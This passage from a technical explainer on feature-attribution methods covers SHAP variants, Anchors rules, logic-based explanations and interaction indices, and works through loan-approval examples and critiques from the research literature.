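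A complete calculation uses every coalition of features. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and thirty have more than a billion, so the program usually evaluates only a sample. For each coalition, it queries the model once per background row, so 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows require 200,000 queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000 for tabular data.

Chen and colleagues tested several sampling methods on tree ensembles whose exact scores they could compute. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement made KernelSHAP the fastest to converge on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that spent more queries on features with variable contributions did better, probably because many of the features had little or no effect. Repeating a KernelSHAP run and comparing the scores shows whether the sample was large enough. Checking the total is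 not enough, because the scores add up correctly even when the individual scores are still noisy.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a family of faster algorithms for decision trees and ensembles such as random forests. They work from the trees' structure instead of querying the trees. An input reaches a leaf only if it passes the tests on the path to it, so the algorithms can treat each leaf as a small game among the features on its path and add up the results across leaves. For an ensemble, they add up the trees' scores.

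TreeSHAP has two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background data and computes the baseline or marginal scores exactly. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. At a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. This approximates the conditional scores, but with some bias, because the shares depend only on the tests higher up in the tree.

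| | KernelSHAP | Interventional TreeSHAP | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | queries only | the trees | the trees and their training counts |
| Absent features | background rows | background rows | both branches, weighted |
| Result | an estimate that varies between runs, unless it uses every coalition | exact for the chosen background | the same every time, but approximate |
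| Cost grows with | coalitions × background rows | tree size × background rows | leaves × depth² |

Anyone with access to the trees has little reason to use KernelSHAP on them, but an outside auditor who can only query the model has to use it. The two versions of TreeSHAP can give different scores for the same prediction, so naming TreeSHAP without the version doesn't fully describe the method.

SHAP scores are even easier to compute for linear models. If absent features take background values independently, each feature's score is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its background average. For income in the scorecard, that is 4/6 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3, as in the table above.

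### How hard exact scores are to compute

Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For trees and certain logical circuits, the values can be computed quickly. A complete table of a model's outputs also makes the calculation simple, but the table doubles in size with each added yes/no feature. Marques-Silva cautions against reading too much into worst-case results. He gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does.

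Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked the SHAP software on models whose exact scores were known. They ran it on 3,200 inputs from six datasets with yes/no features and counted the pairs of features that it ranked in the wrong order. It ranked every pair correctly for only 3.5% of the inputs. For 70%, it got at most eight pairs wrong, out of 45 in the largest datasets. The test counts swapping two almost equal scores the same as swapping two very different ones, so it does not show how serious the errors were. The result is still poor for problems with no more than ten features.

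Conditional scores also have a problem that faster algorithms can't solve. Computing them requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and the data may be too sparse to provide one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few other rows will have exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average. The methods they consider most promising train a second model to supply the missing values or predict the average output, but that model's accuracy is hard to check.

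### Correlated features

The choice between marginal and conditional scores matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has an income and whether they have a payslip on file. Half of the applicants have both, and the other half have neither. A model outputs 1 for applicants with an income and 0 for those without, and does not use the payslip column.

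For an applicant with both an income and a payslip, the base value is 1/2 and the two features share the remaining 1/2. The marginal method gives all of it to income, because changing the payslip never changes the output. The conditional method gives each feature 1/4. A payslip implies an income, so whichever feature is added first gets the full 1/2, and SHAP averages over the two orders.

People who prefer marginal scores consider the payslip's 1/4 a mistake. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly object that SHAP's formulation can give substantial credit to features that play no role in the model. Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Body mass index still got a high conditional score because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model uses. An engineer using these scores to decide which column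 to fix would waste time on body mass index.

The objection to marginal scores is that they depend on impossible inputs. Suppose a fault makes the lender's model output 5 for anyone with a payslip but no income. No such person exists, so the faulty model gives every real applicant the same output as the original.

| Model | Method | Income | Payslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
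| Original | conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Faulty | marginal | −3/4 | 5/4 |
| Faulty | conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Income now seems to count heavily against the applicant, although every real applicant with an income gets a higher output than every real applicant without one. When only the payslip is present, the program averages the output over people with and without an income, which gives (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Adding income then brings the output down to 1.

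Faculty's *Getting explainability right part 2*, a blog post by a company promoting its own method, makes this argument with American census data. Filling in features independently can produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate who is both married and single. In Faculty's model of income, marital status had a far higher marginal score than relationship status, but the two scored about equally under Faculty's method. Faculty calls the equal scores correct. They fairly describe the information behind the predictions, since the two columns largely overlap. But if the model relies mostly on marital status, the unequal scores describe the model better.

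Conditional scores are useful to a regulator who suspects that a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic through some other column. Marginal scores would give the characteristic zero if the model never reads it. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for studying how the model computes its output and conditional scores for studying the information it depends on. That seems right, but it is then important to report which kind the software used. Methods based on causal graphs divide the credit differently, but for most applications nobody knows the graph.

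### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies even when the features are independent and the scores are exact. They call a set of features an explanation if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and no smaller part of the set does. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such explanation. For the applicant in Model A, the explanations are income with collateral and income with guarantor, so all three features are relevant.

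One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples can be restated as a loan decision. A lender approves applicants with an income if they have collateral, and applicants without an income if they have a guarantor. One applicant has an income and a guarantor but no collateral, so the lender refuses her. Her guarantor is irrelevant because the lender refuses everyone who has an income but no collateral. Yet if all eight combinations of these features are equally likely, SHAP gives her guarantor a value of 1/8. That value comes entirely from coalitions in which her income is unknown, where having a guarantor raises the average output.

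In that example, the relevant features still have larger absolute scores, −1/4 for income and −3/8 for collateral. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a worse case. A small tree has two yes/no features. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. In the input to explain, both features are 1, so x₁ alone guarantees the output.

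The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. If x₁ is fixed first, the average rises to 1, so x₁ contributes 1/4. If x₂ is fixed first, the average rises to 5/4, and fixing x₁ then lowers it to 1, so x₁ contributes −1/4. The score of x₁ is the average of these two contributions, which is 0. The irrelevant x₂ contributes 1/2 when fixed first and 0 when fixed second, so its score is 1/4.

The result depends on outputs that this input never reaches. If the tree gave 1/2 instead of 3/2 in its last branch, x₁ would score 3/8 and x₂ would score 1/8, which is a sensible ranking. Using a single baseline doesn't reliably help either. With a baseline of 0 for both features, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 1 on the original tree.

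The critics have answered the objection that their examples are too special. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend the argument to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four up, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score for at least one input. The 2026 paper adds continuous models with real-valued inputs. These results show that such models exist, but not how often training produces one. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

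SHAP's defenders can reply that "irrelevant" here has a narrow meaning. The tree does use x₂, and x₂ affects the gap between the prediction and the average, which SHAP is designed to divide among the features. This explains where the score comes from, but someone who reads the ranking as a list of what decided the case would still be wrong about the tree. Another defence, which Létoffé and colleagues quote, is that SHAP has more than 34,000 citations and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They rightly reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

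In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that Shapley values were inadequate for explanation and that a corrected definition would probably be too slow to compute. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead attributed the problem to the value function. Their corrected function gives a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature tree, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

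*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, accepts that SHAP violates a natural condition on irrelevant features and proposes different measures. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) lists further alternatives, including one that uses indices of voting power.

For Model A, the repaired scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as with the "no" baseline. They have a drawback when the output is a number, as with the scorecard. Only all three features together guarantee an output of exactly 1, so each gets 1/3, even though income is worth four times as much as collateral. Létoffé and colleagues let the user set a tolerance within which outputs count as equal. A tolerance of 1/6 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 again. At 1/3, income alone is enough, so it gets a score of 1 and the other two features get 0. The user therefore has to choose a tolerance instead of background data.

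A tool called nuSHAP implements the repair. Its developers compared its rankings of the top five features with SHAP's, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result, because the average overlap was 0 on images of handwritten digits but 0.84 on the iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements. Low overlap also shows only that the two tools measure different things. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only on a sample of inputs, so a feature can score zero just because the sample contained no case in which it mattered.

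## Explaining a decision with an Anchors rule

For a film review, Anchors might return the rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model predicts positive", which holds almost regardless of the other words. LIME would instead give each word a weight, and a reader might expect "not" to make a positive prediction more likely in any review that contains it. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors partly to prevent this mistake, since readers can see which inputs a rule applies to.

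### Precision and coverage

The precision of a rule is the share of perturbations satisfying it for which the model gives the same prediction as for the original input. Its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. In symbols:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A)

cov(A) = P(A(z) = 1), with z drawn from D

Here f is the model, x is the input, and A(z) is 1 if z satisfies the rule A. D is the distribution of perturbations, and D(z | A) is the same distribution with the rule's conditions held fixed.

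A rule counts as an anchor if x satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95. Anchors can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is usually 0.05. With these values, the rule may fail for up to one perturbation in twenty, and there is up to a one-in-twenty chance that its precision is actually below τ. If several rules qualify, Anchors looks for the one with the most coverage.

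The table gives every possible rule for the applicant with income, collateral and a guarantor under Model A, assuming yes and no are equally likely for each feature.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income and collateral | 1 | 1/4 |
| income and guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |
| collateral and guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
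| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

"Income and collateral" and "income and guarantor" tie for the most coverage among the rules that reach 0.95 precision, but Anchors returns only one of them. A loan officer who sees "income and collateral" learns that these two are enough, but not that a guarantor could replace the collateral. She might then wrongly discourage an applicant who has an income and a guarantor but no collateral.

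### The search

With many features, there are too many rules to test them all, so Anchors builds rules up one condition at a time.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that the original input satisfies.
3. Query the model on perturbations that satisfy the new rules, and keep the B rules that seem most precise. This set is called the beam.
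4. For each rule in the beam, continue querying until its precision is clearly above or below τ.
5. If a rule qualifies and has more coverage than the best anchor so far, record it as the new best.
6. Go back to step 2, dropping any extension that does not have more coverage than the best anchor. Stop when no extensions are left.

Dropping rules in step 6 is safe because adding conditions can never increase coverage. The search keeps several rules in the beam because, with only one, it could not undo a bad early choice.

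Step 3 would waste many queries if it gave every rule the same number. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of which rule to query as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each rule is a machine, and a query returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. To find the single best rule, their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. It repeatedly queries two rules: the one with the highest average result and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than ε above the first rule's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best available. Ribeiro and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and a beam of ten rules.

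Checking a rule against the threshold also takes queries. By the simplest calculation, a rule that never fails needs 59 perturbations before we can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 0.95, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

For the loan, income is the most precise rule in the first round but does not qualify. Both tied rules qualify in the second round. The published algorithm replaces its best anchor only if a new one has strictly more coverage, so it keeps whichever tied rule it checks first. Programs usually estimate coverage from samples too, so chance can also decide which rule is kept. The documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, gives a default of 10,000 samples.

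### The perturbation distribution

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and take the rest of the row from another record. This preserves the correlations among the replaced features, unlike LIME's column-by-column sampling. It can still produce odd combinations, such as when the rule fixes the age at 17 and the other values come from a surgeon's record. For images, they lay another picture over the patches outside the rule.

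For text, the Anchors paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released code, by default, simply gives each word outside the rule a one-half chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". The code also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the most coverage, since measuring coverage requires a collection of documents that the user may not have.

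The choice of distribution can change the rule even when the model stays the same. Suppose that half of all applicants have an income, 90% have collateral and 60% have a guarantor, all independently. Only 4% then lack both kinds of security, so the precision of "income" in Model A rises from 0.75 to 0.96. That is high enough for Anchors to return "income" alone, although Model A refuses every applicant who has neither collateral nor a guarantor.

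A rule's precision can also be lower than stated on more realistic data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) ran Anchors with a precision threshold of 0.95 on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. The rules' precision was much lower than the threshold when the perturbations came from a model of what such digits look like.

### How well people predicted the model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 26 students predict a model's output on new cases. The students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tables, and in these one model predicted whether an adult earns more than $50,000 and another predicted whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. The other two tasks each used one picture and a model that answers questions about it.

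For each table, the students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. At each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random test cases. Each student saw LIME explanations for one table and Anchors explanations for the other. For the pictures, half the students saw LIME first and then Anchors, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. They predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. The researchers asked the students to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

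In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of predictions that were correct, and the second is the percentage of cases for which students made a prediction.

| | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
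| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | – | – |

Students with one anchor were right at least 93% of the time when they made a prediction, but they made far fewer predictions than students with LIME. Multiplying accuracy by the share of cases predicted gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases each group got right. For the first picture, students with LIME got about 41% of all cases right and 30% wrong, while those with Anchors got 30% right and 2% wrong. Students with LIME made more correct predictions in all six comparisons, and many more mistakes in four. On the rearrest task after one explanation, both groups got about 1% of cases wrong, but LIME users got 54% right and Anchors users 24%. On the income task after two explanations, both groups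 got about 8% wrong, but LIME users got 71% right and Anchors users 54%.

The study is therefore good evidence that anchors help people recognize when they don't know what a model will do, but weaker evidence that anchors give a better overall picture of the model. The students did find anchors easier to use. They averaged between 4 and 14 seconds per prediction with one anchor, compared with 9 to 29 seconds with one LIME explanation, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

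Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users on three tables of data, with three models each. Anchors correctly predicted the model's answer for 93% to 99.7% of the test cases to which they applied. LIME's linear model, applied to every test case, was right only 66% to 81% of the time. The researchers also let the simulated LIME user abstain, with a cut-off tuned to match the precision of Anchors. LIME then covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine combinations of table and model. A real user could not tune the cut-off this way, because that requires knowing the model's answers on the test set.

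Single rules often covered very few cases. For a boosted-tree model on the rearrest data, each rule covered 4.8% of test cases on average. Ten rules chosen to cover as many different cases as possible together covered about half of them.

### Long, empty and conflicting rules

A long rule with tiny coverage usually means that the input is close to the model's decision boundary. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gives a married blue-collar worker a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record would reverse the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of the twelve possible conditions. The reader learns little from it except that the case is borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here.

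The opposite problem is an empty rule, with a coverage of 1. If a lender refuses 97% of applicants, the prediction "refuse" has a precision of 0.97 without any conditions, so every refused applicant can get an empty explanation. Alibi's documentation describes this as typical of very imbalanced data.

Sometimes no rule reaches the precision threshold. A rule that fixed every feature to its exact value would have a precision of 1, but Anchors sorts numeric columns into bins, and the model may treat two salaries in the same bin differently. When no rule reaches the threshold, Alibi returns the failed rule with the most coverage, so the user should check the reported precision even with a threshold of 0.95.

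Two anchors can also conflict. For the lender with 90% collateral and 60% guarantors, Anchors explains one approval with the rule "income". It explains another applicant's refusal with "no collateral and no guarantor". This second applicant also has an income, so she satisfies both rules, which give opposite predictions. Both are valid anchors, because she belongs to the 4% for whom the first rule may fail.

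Two Anchors rules conflict when they give different predictions for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely and suggested alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to search for conflicts and found that Anchors does not prevent them. Their test counts a conflict if any possible input satisfies both rules, even if nothing like it occurs in practice, so the result doesn't show how often users would run into one.

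For the lender, raising the threshold to 0.97 removes the conflict, because "income" no longer qualifies. But when *ReasonX* (2026) tested Anchors on 100 inputs per dataset, higher thresholds led to longer rules with less coverage.

### Anchors and LIME on text

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough that the right explanation is obvious. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the largest weight and "not" and "bad" smaller, equal ones. Anchors returns only "good", which is correct by the method's definition because that word is enough for a positive label and makes the shortest rule. However, Anchors returns the same rule for a classifier that checks only for "good".

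Another result is harder to defend. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the Anchors rule contains both words, but if we add a fifth "very" to the review, the rule no longer includes "very".

This happens because Anchors removes each occurrence of a word separately. If the rule contains only "good", the prediction changes only when every "very" is removed. With four occurrences, the chance of this is 1/16, so the precision is 0.9375, just below the threshold. With five, the chance is 1/32 and the precision is 0.969, which is above the threshold even though the classifier still requires "very". LIME doesn't have this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

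Lopardo and Garreau also trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and compared each explanation with the model's most heavily weighted words. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, and LIME did better overall. LIME was also faster, while Anchors took an average of 34 seconds per IMDB review. (*MAnchors* (2025) tries to reduce this cost by reusing earlier rules.)

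The test favours LIME, because a sufficient set of words need not contain the most important ones. *A Sea of Words* helps explain the low scores. When a model is very confident, many short rules reach the threshold, and the code picks among them more or less at random. When Lopardo and colleagues kept only Yelp reviews with model confidence below 0.75, the overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.80. An anchor for a confident prediction is therefore often one of many equally good ones.

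### Checking rules against exact logic

The Anchors paper says informally that once a rule holds, changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and argues that the rule should then be provable for every possible input. The formal definition is weaker, so a rule that fails such a proof may still be a valid anchor. The proofs are still useful because they show how far anchors are from a guarantee.

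Logic-based methods do offer a guarantee. They find minimal sufficient sets of features, which the previous section used to define relevance and which Marques-Silva calls abductive explanations. To find one, a program fixes all the features and then tries releasing them one at a time. After each release, a solver searches for an input that has the same values for the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds such an input, the program fixes the released feature again.

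For our applicant, releasing income would allow a refusal, so income stays fixed. Releasing collateral is safe because the income and the guarantor remain. The guarantor must then stay fixed, so the explanation is "income and guarantor". If we tried releasing the guarantor before the collateral, the explanation would be "income and collateral".

One run of this procedure leaves out the alternative, as Anchors does, but logic-based methods can also list every such explanation. They can also find the smallest sets of features whose change could reverse the decision, which here are income alone, or collateral and guarantor together. However, the solver needs a full description of the model. In a 2024 survey, Marques-Silva reports that medium-sized and large neural networks were still difficult for these methods, although newer ones make progress by guaranteeing the prediction only for inputs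 close to the original.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a solver to check explanations of boosted-tree models on five datasets. For LIME, they treated the top features as if they were a rule.

| Dataset | Anchors not sufficient | LIME not sufficient | Average length, Anchors | Average length, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
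| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave it as many features as an exact explanation, and longer sets are more likely to be sufficient. The lending result shows that anchors can almost always be sufficient when a model relies on one or two features. For German credit, an exact explanation needs nine features on average, so a rule with two was unlikely to be enough.

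These percentages don't show how often a user would be misled, because one counterexample anywhere in the input space makes a rule fail, even if that input could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated this kind of test with known constraints on the inputs, which ruled out some of the counterexamples. Anchors, LIME and SHAP still gave some incorrect explanations on most datasets.

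Some counterexamples to Anchors rules are real cases. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a very small model to classify animals. When it classified a pit viper as a reptile, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model calls it an amphibian. The rule also includes hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for text, an idealized version of Anchors never includes a word that the model ignores, but they found that the actual code sometimes does.

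*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports that Anchors' rules for decision trees were neither precise nor short, and often included features that the tree had not tested to reach the prediction. Including an untested feature is not always a mistake. Suppose Model A is a tree that tests income, then collateral, and tests for a guarantor only if there is no collateral. It approves our applicant without testing for a guarantor, yet "income and guarantor" is an entirely correct rule.

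### Conjunctions, alternatives and degrees

Anchors can express one kind of interaction that a list of scores cannot. The rule "income and collateral" means that the two features together are enough for the decision, and its precision of 1 means that there are no exceptions. LIME's coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 don't show this.

An Anchors rule can't express alternatives, because it joins conditions only with "and". The best description of Model A's approvals is "income, and either collateral or a guarantor". This has a precision of 1, and its coverage of 3/8 is higher than that of either tied anchor. "Income and secured" would be just as good and shorter, but "secured" is not one of the inputs.

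A rule also leaves out how much each feature matters. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose scorecard total is at least 5/6. The scorecard then approves exactly the same applicants as Model A and gets the same anchors, although it gives income four times the weight of collateral. An "and" in a rule also doesn't prove that the model combines features in any special way, because the scorecard only adds them up and the "and" comes from the cut-off.

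## Finding interactions that single scores hide

Suppose a lender asks about second jobs on two forms, and a program flags the application if exactly one form has a "yes". This is an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Yes and no are equally likely on each form. One applicant answers "yes" on both, so the program outputs 0.

With equal weights, LIME gives both answers a coefficient of 0. Its surrogate predicts 0.5 for all four possible applicants, so its R-squared is also 0. SHAP starts from a base value of 0.5. The average output stays at 0.5 when one answer is known and falls to 0 when both are known, so the answer added second gets a credit of −0.5. Each answer is added second in half of the orders, so each scores −0.25.

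Neither list shows that the answers matter only together. Someone who trusted LIME's coefficients would conclude that the program ignores both forms. SHAP's scores look like two separate reasons, and this applicant would get the same scores from a model that starts at 1 and subtracts 1/2 for each "yes". But changing one "yes" to "no" would raise that model's output to 1/2 and the exclusive-or's to 1. Changing both would raise the subtracting model's output to 1 and leave the exclusive-or's at 0.

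Anchors handles this case better. A rule that uses either answer alone has a precision of only 1/2, so the anchor has to include both. But the anchor still doesn't show the applicant that two "no" answers would have been equally safe.

### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

If absent features count as "no", Model A is a short polynomial:

IC + IG − ICG

Each letter is 1 if the applicant has that feature and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are the two routes to approval. The last term corrects for counting an applicant twice when she has both kinds of security.

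Each coefficient is the joint effect of a set of features beyond what its smaller subsets explain. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. To compute it, we add and subtract the values of the coalitions inside the set, switching sign each time the coalition size drops by one. For all three features, this gives v(ICG) − v(IC) − v(IG) − v(CG) + v(I) + v(C) + v(G) = 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −1.

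Shapley values split each term equally among the features in it. Income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and collateral and guarantor each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These scores match the averages over the six orders. No feature in Model A has a term of its own, so all three scores come entirely from joint effects. The scorecard, (4/6)I + (1/6)C + (1/6)G, has only single-feature terms, so its scores include no joint effects.

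Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to the equal split. They study explanations of a change from one input to another, such as when a refused applicant opens a checking account and clears her credit history. They argue that if the joint benefit begins only once she has the account, the account deserves more than half of it. Their method divides each feature's change into small steps and credits each step.

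If the output is x²y and both inputs move from 0 to 1, the whole change of 1 is a joint effect, so Shapley values give 1/2 to each input. With very small steps, the new method gives 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y, because the output responds more strongly to x along the way. Belahcen and Mussard report that their split changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases on a German credit dataset. The shares for Model A stay equal, because a yes/no feature has no halfway point and the method has to interpolate between the two answers. Even an unequal split leaves one number per feature unless the software reports the joint effects separately.

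### Scores for pairs

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of features its own score. For a coalition S that contains neither feature, it measures how much the joint effect of adding both differs from the sum of their separate effects:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over all such coalitions. With three features, the only such coalitions are the empty one and the one containing only the remaining feature, and each has weight 1/2.

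For income and collateral in Model A, the quantity is 1 when the applicant has no guarantor and 0 when she has one, so the index is 1/2. Income and guarantor also have an index of 1/2. For collateral and guarantor, the quantity is 0 without income. With income, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either kind of security is enough on its own. Their index is therefore −1/2.

The negative sign here means redundancy. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls an interaction redundant if the combined influence is less than the sum of the parts, and synergistic if it is more. This reading works when both features push the output in the same direction. The exclusive-or also has an index of −1/2, but its two inputs are not redundant, since knowing only one of them tells you nothing about the output.

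SHAP software usually shows the interaction indices in a square table. Each pair of features has two cells, and each cell holds half of the pair's index. The diagonal holds what is left of each feature's SHAP score after subtracting the other cells in its row.

| | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Collateral | 1/4 | 1/6 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
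| Guarantor | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each row adds up to a feature's ordinary SHAP score. For the scorecard, the diagonal would be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and every other cell would be 0, so the table separates two models that SHAP scores alone could not. It also works for the exclusive-or, where the diagonal cells are 0 and the two shared cells are −1/4 each.

In Model A, the diagonal entries, usually called main effects, don't measure the effect of any feature on its own, because no applicant gets a loan with only one of the three features. The 1/6s arise because the table has no place for the three-way term, −ICG, and spreads it over the pairs and the diagonal.

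The sign of an interaction also depends on whether the method counts additions or removals. Adding both collateral and a guarantor to an application that has income gains 1, while the separate gains sum to 2, so the interaction is −1. Removing both from the full application loses 1, while the separate losses sum to 0, so the interaction is +1.

In *Beyond feature attribution*, Oh (2026) confuses removing features with adding them. The method shuffles one feature, then another, then both, and subtracts the two separate changes from the joint change. Shuffling removes a feature's information, but Oh interprets a positive result as synergy, which is correct only when features are added. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and both are "yes" in the case being explained. If the model requires both, which is a clear case of synergy, the formula gives −1/4. If either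 one is enough, it gives +1/4. Oh also describes the method's main effects as strictly isolated, but they include interactions. Each main effect is the change from shuffling one feature while the others stay in place, so it includes the full joint effect of that feature with any other.

### Where the larger terms go

If the user asks for pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index instead reports the exact effect of changing each feature alone from the baseline, and splits each joint effect of three or more features equally among the pairs it contains. For Model A, the joint effect of −1 for all three features adds −1/3 to each pair's score.

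| Method | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | I with C | I with G | C with G | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | | | | |
| SHAP interaction values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | |
| Every term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Every row adds up to 1, the difference between Model A's output and the baseline. For this model, Shapley-Taylor is easier to interpret because it correctly gives no credit to single features, but its pair scores still contain shares of the three-way term. Only the last row contains no such shares, and it is complete because the model has just three features. All of these scores depend on the background data, as ordinary SHAP scores do.

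Adding pairs of features brings an explanation much closer to the model. LIME's linear surrogate for Model A had an R-squared of 0.73 with equal weights. Adding a term for each pair raises it to 0.93, and adding a term for all three features together raises it to 1.

The difficulty is the number of terms.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
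| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A loan officer could read scores for three pairs of features, but probably not for 190. Computing the scores also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that general software for interaction indices handles at most about 20 features. If each word is a feature, a paragraph of text easily has 100.

### Searching long inputs for a few interactions

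Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the two words together. Masking "never" changes the language model's prediction from positive to negative.

SPEX avoids listing all possible interactions by assuming that only a few matter. It describes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A term adds its coefficient if an even number of the features in its set are masked and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for yes/no inputs. SPEX looks for the large coefficients in four steps.

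1. Query the model on carefully chosen groups of masks. The outputs of each group can be sorted into a few hundred bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients.
2. Look for bins in which one large coefficient dominates.
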